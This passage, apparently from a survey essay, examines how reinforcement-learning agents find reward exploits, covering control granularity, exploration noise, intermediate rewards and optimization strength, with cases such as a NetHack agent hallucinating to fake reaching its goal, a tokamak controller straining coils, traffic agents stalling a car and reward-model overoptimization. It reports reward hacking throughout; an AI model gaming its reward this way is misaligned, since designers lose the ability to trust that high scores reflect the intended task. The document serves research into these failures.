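In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016), Peng and van de Panne compared four kinds of action: torques, target angles, target joint speeds and muscle activations. They trained a simulated biped, dog and raptor to copy seven motions, such as walking and running. All the networks started from random weights and acted 60 times a second. Target angles led to the fastest learning on most motions, while torques gave some of the worst final results on every motion.

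The difference was largest for the more complicated bodies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the running biped scored 0.90 with torques and 0.91 with target angles. In one of the raptor's two running tasks, the scores were 0.61 and 0.95. When Peng and van de Panne made the networks act less often, performance also fell faster with torques than with target angles.

Torques did better when there was no motion to copy. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, rewarded simulated characters simply for moving forward and staying up, and averaged the results over ten runs. Policies that set target angles often learned faster at first but could end with a lower reward than those that set torques. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of their four-legged robot, the torque policy also learned slowly at first but ended with a higher return than policies that set target angles, for all three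 values of k_p tested.

Chen and colleagues' result is what one would expect if direct control adds good policies but makes them harder to find. Their torque policy acted 200 times a second, as often as the PD controller it replaced, so it could have calculated the PD formula itself. Under the same torque limits, it could therefore do anything the target-angle policy could. In Reda and colleagues' comparison, each policy could do things the other could not, because the torque policy acted 60 times a second while the PD controller updated the torques 300 times a second.

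These experiments measured learning, and none of them counted how often each kind of control led to behaviour the designers did not want. Peng and van de Panne rewarded characters for staying close to a given motion, so a bizarre gait would have scored badly. Reda and colleagues reported the return, which may be high for either a good walk or an exploit.

Both papers mention possible exploits. Peng and van de Panne noticed that the dog's torque policy coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground, despite an unnatural jitter. Their software ended an attempt when the dog's trunk touched the ground for an extended period, and they suspected that the jitter kept each contact too short to count as a fall. Reda and colleagues noticed a more ordinary problem with PD control, in which the policy chooses target angles. Their characters earned a bonus for not falling over, and a policy could collect it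 by holding a standing pose with one fixed set of angles. If the suspicion about the dog is right, torque control produced the stranger exploit, but PD control made an ordinary one easier to find.

Reda and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied a character's torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Each higher limit allowed every torque that a lower one did, and the higher limits led to higher rewards. Below a certain limit, the character did not learn to walk at all. Reda and colleagues warn that high limits also tend to produce unnatural behaviour. The experiment varied the strength of the controls rather than their fineness, but the results fit the idea that training can find more behaviours when more are reachable, including ones that designers don't want.

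### The humanoid without its reset

What an agent can reach depends on the environment's rules as well as its actions. The humanoid that slid along on its hips shows how much one rule can matter. In the usual walking task, an attempt ends as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this reset saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and thrash on the ground for the rest of the attempt. The penalties for thrashing would then count against its earlier good steps.

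Batra and colleagues removed the reset to see what would happen. They trained the humanoid with PPGA, their method from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023). PPGA combines PPO with a search for variety and builds an archive of high-scoring gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. In one gait, the humanoid moves forward by jumping, with its left foot on the ground 30 per cent of the time and its right foot 22 per cent.

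The researchers had assumed that a gait with both figures at zero was impossible. Once they removed the reset, the agent immediately fell over. It learned to propel itself with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air, and both figures were close to zero.

Finer control cannot explain why this gait appeared, because the researchers had changed a rule, not the controls. The robot's joints could always make the movement, but the reset had ended every attempt before the movement could begin. In the notation above, A stayed the same while f changed, and the reachable set grew.

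Fine control may still have been necessary. Sliding quickly on the hips could take careful coordination, and nobody has reported rounding the torques, or holding each one for longer, to test whether the gait still works. The search method may have mattered too. PPGA looks for gaits with different amounts of foot contact, so it favours this kind of discovery, whereas an algorithm that rewarded only speed might have produced an ordinary run. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar case, also from an algorithm that collects varied behaviours, in which a six-legged robot flipped upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

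### The tokamak's extra coils

Researchers changed the controls of a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma in place. This tokamak has 19 magnetic coils, and each had previously needed its own controller (Google DeepMind, 2022). The system in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* replaced those controllers with a single neural network. It adjusted the voltages about 10,000 times a second, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*. For 19 coils, that comes to about 190,000 settings a second, compared with about 1,100 for the humanoid.

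Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, described the first successful controller. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. It used coils meant for a different purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them that way, but the agent did not. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid it would eventually break the tokamak.

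The team took those coils out of the agent's action space and retrained it. The new controller kept the plasma stable without straining the machine. Removing the coils cannot have raised the best attainable proxy score, but the agent could still do the task well enough with its remaining actions. The team could instead have added a penalty for strain to the reward, but the agent would still have been able to reach the dangerous states, and the team would have had to rely on training to keep it out of them.

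The retraining shows that this exploit depended on those particular coils, which is not very surprising, since a controller cannot misuse a coil it does not have. The more informative result is that the agent then did the job properly with the remaining coils, even though the team apparently did not make its control of them coarser or slower. This suggests that the problem was which controls the agent had, not how finely or how often it could adjust them. A controller that could only switch the extra coils fully on or off might have strained the machine just as badly. But this is only one case, and the remaining coils may simply have been less able to cause damage.

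## How exploration from scratch finds rare states

Having the extra coils made it possible for the tokamak controller to misuse them, but it still had to find out what they could do. An agent that learns from scratch has nobody to copy, so its first discoveries have to come from chance. However, random actions mostly don't explain the extreme exploits of agents that act many times a second. Independent random actions tend to cancel out, and the faster the agent acts, the more completely they do so.

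### Epsilon-greedy and Gaussian noise

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes undirected exploration, which picks exploratory actions at random, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has already seen to steer it towards unfamiliar or informative situations.

Epsilon-greedy suits agents that choose from a list of actions. The agent estimates the return from each action. At each step, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks from the whole list at random, with equal probability for each action. It then updates its estimates. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, each action other than the one with the highest estimate has a 2.5 per cent chance of being chosen at each step.

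A particular sequence of k exploratory actions therefore has probability (ε/|A|)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*). In this example, the probability for ten steps is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. The agent could in principle reach any state in its reachable set, but in practice it stays close to what it already does. Dabney and colleagues show this on a simulated grid, where the best policy known to the agent was to walk straight down from the top. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that path. Even when all its actions were random, it needed a great many steps to reach the bottom corners.

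Agents with continuous controls usually explore with Gaussian noise. Their actions follow the formula

a = μ(s) + σ(s)z,

where μ(s) is the average action that the network outputs in state s, σ(s) is the size of the noise, and z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the average torque for a joint is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, about two-thirds of the torques will fall between 0.05 and 0.15. Korenkevych, Mahmood and colleagues (2019), in *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with random starting weights explores with little more than noise around zero. That is why an untrained humanoid twitches.

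### Why fast random actions cancel out

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that epsilon-greedy exploration disappears as the time step shrinks. They describe the environment by an equation ds/dt = F(s, a), which gives the rate at which the state s changes while the agent takes action a. The agent holds each action for a time δt and then chooses again. As δt approaches zero, its path through the environment converges to the solution of

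ds/dt = (1 − ε) F(s, π(s)) + ε E[F(s, a)].

Here π(s) is the action that the agent currently rates best, and E[F(s, a)] is the average effect of a random action. The state's rate of change is a weighted average of the effect of the action rated best and the average effect of a random one. The equation is deterministic, so an agent that starts twice from the same state will follow the same path both times.

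Suppose a robot on a straight track can drive forwards or backwards at 1 metre per second, it currently rates driving forwards best, and ε is 0.2. Its random actions push it forwards as often as backwards, so their average effect is zero. In the limit, the robot drives forwards at 0.8 metres per second. It never explores the track behind its starting point, even though it still chooses at random a fifth of the time.

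The proof rests on the law of large numbers. In T seconds the agent makes T/δt choices. The effect of each choice differs from the average effect by an amount proportional to δt, so its variance is proportional to δt². The choices are independent, so their variances add up to something proportional to

(T/δt) × δt² = T δt,

which goes to zero with δt. The full version of the theorem covers any policy that draws its actions independently at each step, so the same reasoning applies to Gaussian noise if σ stays fixed as the steps get shorter.

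A random walk shows how large the effect is at realistic speeds. Let the robot choose forwards or backwards with equal probability every δt seconds. It makes T/δt moves of length vδt, and its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after T seconds is

vδt × √(T/δt) = v√(T δt).

A robot that moves at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, choosing its direction at random each time, typically ends 1 metre from its start if it chooses every 0.1 seconds, and 0.1 metres if it chooses every 0.001 seconds. At the humanoid's interval of 0.015 seconds, the distance would be about 0.4 metres. Each robot could travel 10 metres by always choosing the same direction. The chance of finishing at least 1 metre from the start is about one in three for the robot that chooses every 0.1 seconds, and less than one in 10 billion trillion for the one that chooses every 0.001 seconds. Korenkevych and colleagues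 describe the same problem on real robots, with independent noise at a high action rate "effectively locking the robot in place".

This counts against the simplest version of the fine-control explanation. An agent that can act more often can reach more states but visits fewer of them by chance. But the theorem concerns only how often the agent acts. Rounding the robot's speed to finer or coarser levels would make little difference to how far it drifts.

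Real agents also do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Their time steps are short but not zero, and a foot hitting the floor changes a body's motion abruptly, whereas the theorem assumes that F is smooth. Small differences can also grow. A standing humanoid is unstable, so even weak noise soon tips it over in one direction or another. Random twitching can therefore lead to many different falls, but it is very unlikely to produce a sustained, coordinated movement.

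Short time steps hinder learning as well as exploration. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gain from choosing one action over another for a single step shrinks in proportion to the step length, δt, which makes precise the difficulty that Metelli and colleagues described. In their experiments, the standard algorithm DDPG performed worse with shorter steps on two simulated bodies, Ant and Half-Cheetah. Their own algorithm, which corrects for the shrinking gains, worked well on Ant, but its results on Half-Cheetah still depended on the step length. They suspect this is because Half-Cheetah can settle into several inferior ways of moving, such as walking on its head or its back. An agent can get stuck in one of these odd gaits simply because every small change to it lowers the score.

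### Making random actions last

One remedy is to make each random action resemble the one before it. DDPG's designers used noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which drifts at random while a steady pull draws it back towards zero:

dz = −κz dt + σ dB.

The term dB is a random nudge, σ sets the size of the nudges, and κ sets the strength of the pull. The noise stays similar to its earlier values for roughly 1/κ seconds, however many actions the agent takes in that time, so it doesn't average out as the steps get shorter. If the robot's velocity on the track followed this process, with a typical speed of 1 metre per second and κ = 1, the robot would typically end up about 4.2 metres from its start after 10 seconds. The distance would be almost the same whether the robot made 10 decisions a second or 1,000.

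Korenkevych and colleagues generalized this kind of noise. In the simplest case, each value is

Xₜ = αXₜ₋₁ + √(1 − α²) Zₜ,

where Zₜ is a fresh normal draw. Setting α to 0 gives independent noise, and as α approaches 1 the noise becomes nearly constant. The spread of values at any single step is the same for every α, so the agent travels further without pushing harder. In their experiments, correlated noise led to better learning when rewards were rare and similar or slightly better learning when they were frequent. Increasing the correlation also made up for much of the loss in performance at high action rates.

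López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 100 attempts of 50 steps each. The gripper got an average of 24.5 centimetres from its starting point with independent ("white") noise, 47.0 with moderately correlated ("pink") noise, and 61.4 with strongly correlated ("red") noise.

Travelling further did not make the trained robots perform better. López and Cruz trained 6,000 agents on four tasks, with 48 schedules of correlated noise. Averaged over the tasks, 37 of the schedules led to significantly faster learning than white noise, but none led to significantly better final performance. On a task that involved picking up and placing a block, 15 schedules slowed learning. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) gives one reason why too much correlation can be a drawback. In its simulations of random movement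 in two dimensions, trajectories driven by red noise tended to get stuck at the edges.

Dabney and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for agents that choose from a list of actions. When their agent explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, n. The probability of each n is proportional to 1/n², so most repeats are short but a few are very long. About one exploratory choice in 16 lasts ten steps or more. If an agent with four actions picked a new random action at every step, the chance of ten identical choices in a row would be 1 in 262,144.

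Dabney and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong existing agent. R2D2's average shortfall relative to human players fell from 0.102 to 0.077, where zero means no shortfall. They expect repetition to do worse where long straight runs are useless or dangerous, as in a maze that turns every few steps or a room full of mines.

With either remedy, an agent keeps its fast controls but explores as if they were slower. This may be a good way to find exploits, because the agent can travel far by chance and then use its fast controls to refine whatever it finds. None of these experiments counted unintended behaviour, so this remains a guess.

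### How reward builds up a rare sequence

Better exploration noise still cannot explain how an agent learns a long and precise exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten correct actions in a row, with five choices at each step. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, so an agent that guesses blindly and gets no reward until the whole sequence is right will need about 9.8 million tries on average.

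Now suppose that each correct action raises the proxy reward a little, and that the agent keeps every action that raises it. The agent needs about five tries to find each correct action, or 50 for all ten. If the reward rose only after the fifth and tenth correct actions, the agent would need about 3,125 tries for each half, or 6,250 in total. For a sequence of 20 actions, blind guessing would take about 95 trillion tries, but rewarding each correct action would reduce this to about 100.

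Finer control matters much less when rewards are frequent. With ten choices per step instead of five, the ten-action exploit would take 10 billion blind tries, but only 100 with a reward for each correct action. These figures are idealized, since algorithms such as PPO only make a successful action somewhat more likely, and rewards are often noisy. But frequent rewards still save an enormous number of tries, because the tries needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

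An agent whose random actions barely move it can still end up somewhere extreme, because those actions only have to find the next small improvement. Training then shifts the policy towards that improvement, and later random actions are variations on the new policy. The humanoid earns reward for any forward speed, so training can reinforce a way of shaking its joints that moves it forward by only a few millimetres. Box surfing also came at the end of a series of skills that had each won games. The million-point bug in Q\*bert may be an exception, because nobody knows whether the hops that triggered it earned anything extra along the way.

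David Silver of DeepMind gave a similar account of Go programs in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. In self-play, a program tries small variations and keeps the ones that work. Silver argued that millions of these "micro discoveries" add up to new ideas. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

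Reward feedback also limits which exploits an agent can find. If the early steps of an exploit earn nothing, or lose points, a search guided by reward will tend to miss it even when the controls allow it. Changing the intermediate rewards should therefore uncover new exploits even if the controls stay the same. An experiment with the computer game NetHack illustrates this.

### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

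NetHack is a text-based adventure game from 1987 in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. In one standard test, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent earns 50 points when it stands next to the oracle and nothing before that. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

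Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added intermediate rewards based on a language model's sense of progress. They collected the short messages that NetHack displays during play, such as "The door opens.", and showed pairs of them to the language model Llama 2. For each of 500,000 pairs, the model either picked the message that suggested better play or declined to choose. The researchers trained a reward network on these choices, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for human preferences. They then trained an agent with PPO to maximize

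0.1 × the language model's reward + 10 × the task reward.

To stop the agent from repeatedly collecting the same reward, the researchers divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game, so the second appearance was worth an eighth as much as the first. The agent, which chose every action, was a separate network from the language model and learned to play by trial and error.

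The agent completed the task in about 30 per cent of games, although Dharna and colleagues give a figure of 40 per cent. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed the monster and ate its corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The agent then approached a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the oracle. The scoring software checked only what the neighbouring character looked like, so it recorded a success.

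An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues also tried three established methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and none made meaningful progress on the task. All these agents apparently had the same commands. The researchers made one small change to the game, because the standard version didn't let an agent eat most of the items it carried, but they seem to have used the changed version for every agent. Finer control therefore cannot explain why only one method found the exploit.

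A likelier explanation is that the agent earned small rewards for fighting and for standing over dead monsters long before it first saw a false oracle. It probably did, because the messages the language model ranked highest included reports of killing monsters and the game's prompt about whether to eat a corpse. These early rewards would have broken a very unlikely sequence into easier steps, as in the ten-action example. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers themselves suspected their method was a more powerful search, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

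Two further experiments support this view. In the first, Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping almost the same meaning, and left the controls and the task reward unchanged. The agent then learned to go down into the dungeon and find the real oracle. In the second, they kept the original instructions but counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent again learned to reach the real oracle, though less often than it had reached the false one. So the exploit was easier than the intended solution, but the agent could learn either.

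This case also complicates the idea that human knowledge keeps agents away from strange behaviour. An agent trained on the game's score killed its own pet in 99.4 per cent of games, partly because this earns points. Training on the language model's reward instead reduced this familiar exploit to 33.4 per cent of games. Yet the same kind of reward helped another agent discover a far stranger trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce an exploit when added together. The agent still learned its actions from scratch, so the result does not show how an agent whose policy came from human data would behave.

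### Looking for exploits on purpose

Game companies have a practical reason to study how agents find exploits, because they want to fix the exploits before players find them. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The agent controlled one attacker against the game's computer-controlled goalkeeper and earned rewards for scoring and for taking promising shots. It used the buttons and sticks of an ordinary game controller. The researchers let it act only every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements so that a person could reproduce whatever it found.

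They first trained 20 agents with different random starting weights, and all of them ended up with one of two strategies. Nine took a snapshot from the left of the goal, and 11 took a backhand shot from the right. Learning from scratch therefore produced very little variety, at least in this game. Each agent presumably began with different random movements, but the reward led them all to the same two strategies.

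Fuchs and colleagues then changed the reward. They trained a series of agents, each from a new random start, and gave no reward for a goal that resembled an earlier agent's strategy. A goal counted as similar if it used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the earlier position. In a run of 30 agents, which took 48 hours on one computer, 19 found a new strategy that scored at least 10 per cent of the time. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not thought of and which caused a bug in their records. Six of the strategies in the results they first showed to the game's developers matched exploits that human testers had already found.

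These exploits were probably less extreme than box surfing, because the researchers limited the controls to what a person could do. The first series of agents and a second series of ten each found at least one strategy that the other missed, so an exploit's absence from one series is weak evidence that it does not exist.

A related approach rewards curiosity, which here means reaching states new to the agent. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes several generations of such agents playing Game Boy games, each rewarded only for states that earlier generations had missed. The agents regularly came across special game mechanics, including some that an agent built on a vision-language model did not know about or could not use reliably. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that curiosity has also helped agents cover more of a complex 3D game. It also describes Wuji,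 a system that combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search and found three bugs unknown to the games' developers.

*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that bugs in an unfinished game can disrupt the training of curious agents. It also notes that agents trained to play well may be poorly suited to finding bugs. The 20 hockey agents show why, because an agent that has found one reliable way to score gains nothing by looking for another.

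## Separating the search space from the strength of optimization

The hockey agents' controls, reward and training all affected which exploits they found. To learn how much each factor matters, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. Pan and colleagues came closest to this when they trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations.

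Overall, they find that agents with more optimization power often earn more proxy reward and less true reward. But they count finer control as optimization power, so the separate experiments are more useful here than this overall finding.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In a COVID simulator, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The rules have five levels, and each day the agent can raise, lower or keep the current level. In a diabetes simulator, it chooses a patient's insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent chooses from 18 actions to fly a plane along a river and shoot enemies.

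Some of the proxies weighted the right considerations wrongly, for instance by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replaced one measure with another, for example by using average speed instead of average commute time. One measured speed only near where cars join the highway.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. Three of the abrupt falls happened in traffic. When the proxy was average speed, agents with small networks let the autonomous car join the highway, which slowed the cars behind it a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp. The people in it never got to work, but the average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster.

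The other abrupt fall happened in the COVID task, where the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular. Agents of every network size had the same three actions, so this exploit did not require fine control. The policy was also fairly sensible and did not involve an extreme state.

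The strangest exploit, which is not among the five, came from a Riverraid proxy that rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The game's score served as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, lived longer and scored more points, so the two rewards rose together. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. This is much closer to an extreme state than the early COVID restrictions, and the agents reached it with ordinary joystick actions.

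### Rounding the car's acceleration

Pan and colleagues tested the precision of actions only in the traffic environment. They kept the neural network the same size and varied ε, the increment to which the program rounds the car's acceleration. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

This is the most direct evidence that finer control makes exploits worse, but the flat proxy reward is puzzling. If finer control had let the agent reach an exploit with a higher proxy reward, that reward should have risen. Perhaps several ways of driving earned about the same proxy reward, and training with finer control happened to settle on a worse one. Fairly coarse control would be enough to stop a car on a ramp, since that takes only firm braking. Pan and colleagues report the two rewards at each setting but not how the cars drove, so we can't tell whether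 finer control led to a new exploit or made an existing one easier to learn.

Rounding can also interfere with exploration. Suppose the network outputs an average acceleration of 0 and the training algorithm adds noise of about 0.05. If ε is 0.5, the program rounds nearly every action back to 0, so the agent learns nothing from the noise. If ε is 0.01, most of the variation remains. An agent with coarse actions may therefore fail to find an exploit that it could perform.

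Longer training and a larger network are both common ways to optimize harder, but they had different effects with Pan and colleagues' second Riverraid proxy, which penalized jerky movement too little. With more training, the true reward first rose and then fell. Their summary of the nine proxies lists no fall for this one, apparently because the summary is based on network size. In the COVID task, giving the agent better information through more testing left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

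These experiments cover only one of the three kinds of granularity, in one environment. Pan and colleagues did not vary how often the agent acts or how many controls it sets. They also trained every agent from scratch, so their results cannot show whether doing so matters.

### Optimizing harder with the same controls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the strength of optimization alone. Their agents moved around small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with between two and five actions to choose from. In one version of the experiment, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

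exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q(s, a) is the best proxy return the agent can get after taking that action. Lowering α increases the pressure. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time when α is 1, and 99.995 per cent of the time when α is 0.1.

As the optimization pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Fine control cannot explain these falls. Neither can random exploration, because the program calculated Q from a complete description of the environment.

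Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in true reward geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Together the points form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in some direction across it. If the two directions are similar, moving towards a higher proxy reward at first raises the true reward too. But when the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

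However, most of these falls did not involve bizarre behaviour, because the researchers drew the rewards at random. A case closer to box surfing comes from Half-Cheetah, a standard test environment with a simulated two-legged body. Skalse and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which better optimization produced an agent that cartwheeled and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. Since the environment is standard, earlier agents presumably had the same controls and missed this exploit because their training was weaker. Fine control may have been necessary for the cartwheels, but it was not enough to produce them.

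*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that competence is more dangerous than randomness. In its example, an untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment is safe.

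The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic because people can usually judge a new outcome by comparing it with familiar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting whole groups of outcomes share a value, but the groups remain unrelated. They also prove that limited optimization can do better than none, even with a poor proxy.

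### Chance per try and number of tries

A simple model keeps the two explanations apart. Suppose that each try has a probability p of hitting a certain exploit, and that the tries are independent. All n tries miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try (p) | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

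When the probability p of finding an exploit on each try is small, the probability of finding it within n tries depends almost entirely on the product pn. Making the exploit a thousand times more likely on each try therefore has about the same effect as making a thousand times as many tries. Someone who knows only that an agent found an exploit can't tell whether the exploit was easy to find or the search was long.

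The agent's controls and its starting policy determine p, and the amount of optimization determines n. If the controls make the exploit impossible, p is zero and no number of tries will find it. Otherwise, p depends on how the agent tends to behave at the start. An untrained humanoid and one that has learned to copy human walking could have identical joints but very different chances of sliding along on their hips.

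Finer control can raise or lower p, as in the example of the push at 46 degrees. It can also increase the number of exploits. Suppose that coarse control allows one exploit and fine control allows 1,000, and that each try has a one in a million chance of hitting any given exploit. If no try can hit two at once, the agent with fine control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting some exploit on each try. After 1,000 tries, it has a 63 per cent chance of having found at least one, compared with 0.1 per cent for the agent with coarse control.

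Under this model, a clean test record also proves little. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exploit, a tester needs about 3/p tries, or 3 million if p is one in a million. If 1,000 tries produce no exploit, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 0.3 per cent. An agent that then makes a million tries in training could easily find an exploit that the tester missed.

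### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling fits this model almost exactly. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model learns nothing between answers, so p stays the same. If an exploit outscores every other answer, the program keeps it whenever it appears among the n answers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at most np, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers can make an exploit at most 1,000 times more common.

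Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one, the divergence is the average of

ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

over answers y drawn from π. Its unit is the nat. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave once in 1,000 times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

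KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking every possible answer by its proxy reward and writing u for an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer from π₀ is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The position of the best of n answers has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

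The divergence grows slowly with the number of answers sampled. It is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 12.8 for the best of a million. When the number of answers is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, and one has a higher reward. With enough tries, best-of-n almost always picks the better answer, but the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate only if every answer is rare and n is small enough that the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice.

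The size of the search space can limit the strength of optimization. If an agent has only a few possible outcomes, a short search finds the best one and a longer search adds nothing. But an agent with few actions can still have many possible outcomes. Pan and colleagues' COVID agent chose among three actions each day, so a 200-day attempt allows about 10⁹⁵ different sequences, too many for any realistic search to exhaust. Coarse control limits optimization in this way only when attempts are short or when most sequences lead to the same result.

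### When each try changes the next

Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption that tries are independent. After each batch, training changes the policy, and p changes with it. If pₜ is the chance of hitting the exploit on try t, given that all earlier tries missed, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose that p, the chance of finding the exploit on a single try, starts at one in a million, and that the early steps of the exploit earn some reward, so training doubles p after every 1,000 tries. After 10,000 tries, the chance that the agent has found the exploit is about 64 per cent. If p had stayed at one in a million, that chance would have been about 1 per cent.

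Now suppose that a more ordinary strategy earns reward sooner, and training halves p after every 1,000 tries. The chance of finding the exploit is then only about 0.2 per cent, even if training never ends. This may have happened to the hockey agents, which all settled on one of two ways to score.

The number of tries, n, is by itself a poor measure of optimization strength in reinforcement learning, because the same n can produce a very different search depending on what the reward reinforces during training. Changing the controls or the starting policy can therefore have effects that build up as training continues, rather than multiplying p once.

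*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n sampling with PPO by measuring the KL divergence of each from the initial policy. With best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. With PPO, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. PPO also needed a larger divergence to achieve the same improvement. The paper therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization in different methods. A policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

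### Too much optimization of a reward model

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out how much optimization a learned reward can withstand. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model supplied the true reward. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

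The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula reaches its peak at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, further selection would make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

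Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might learn to favor length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

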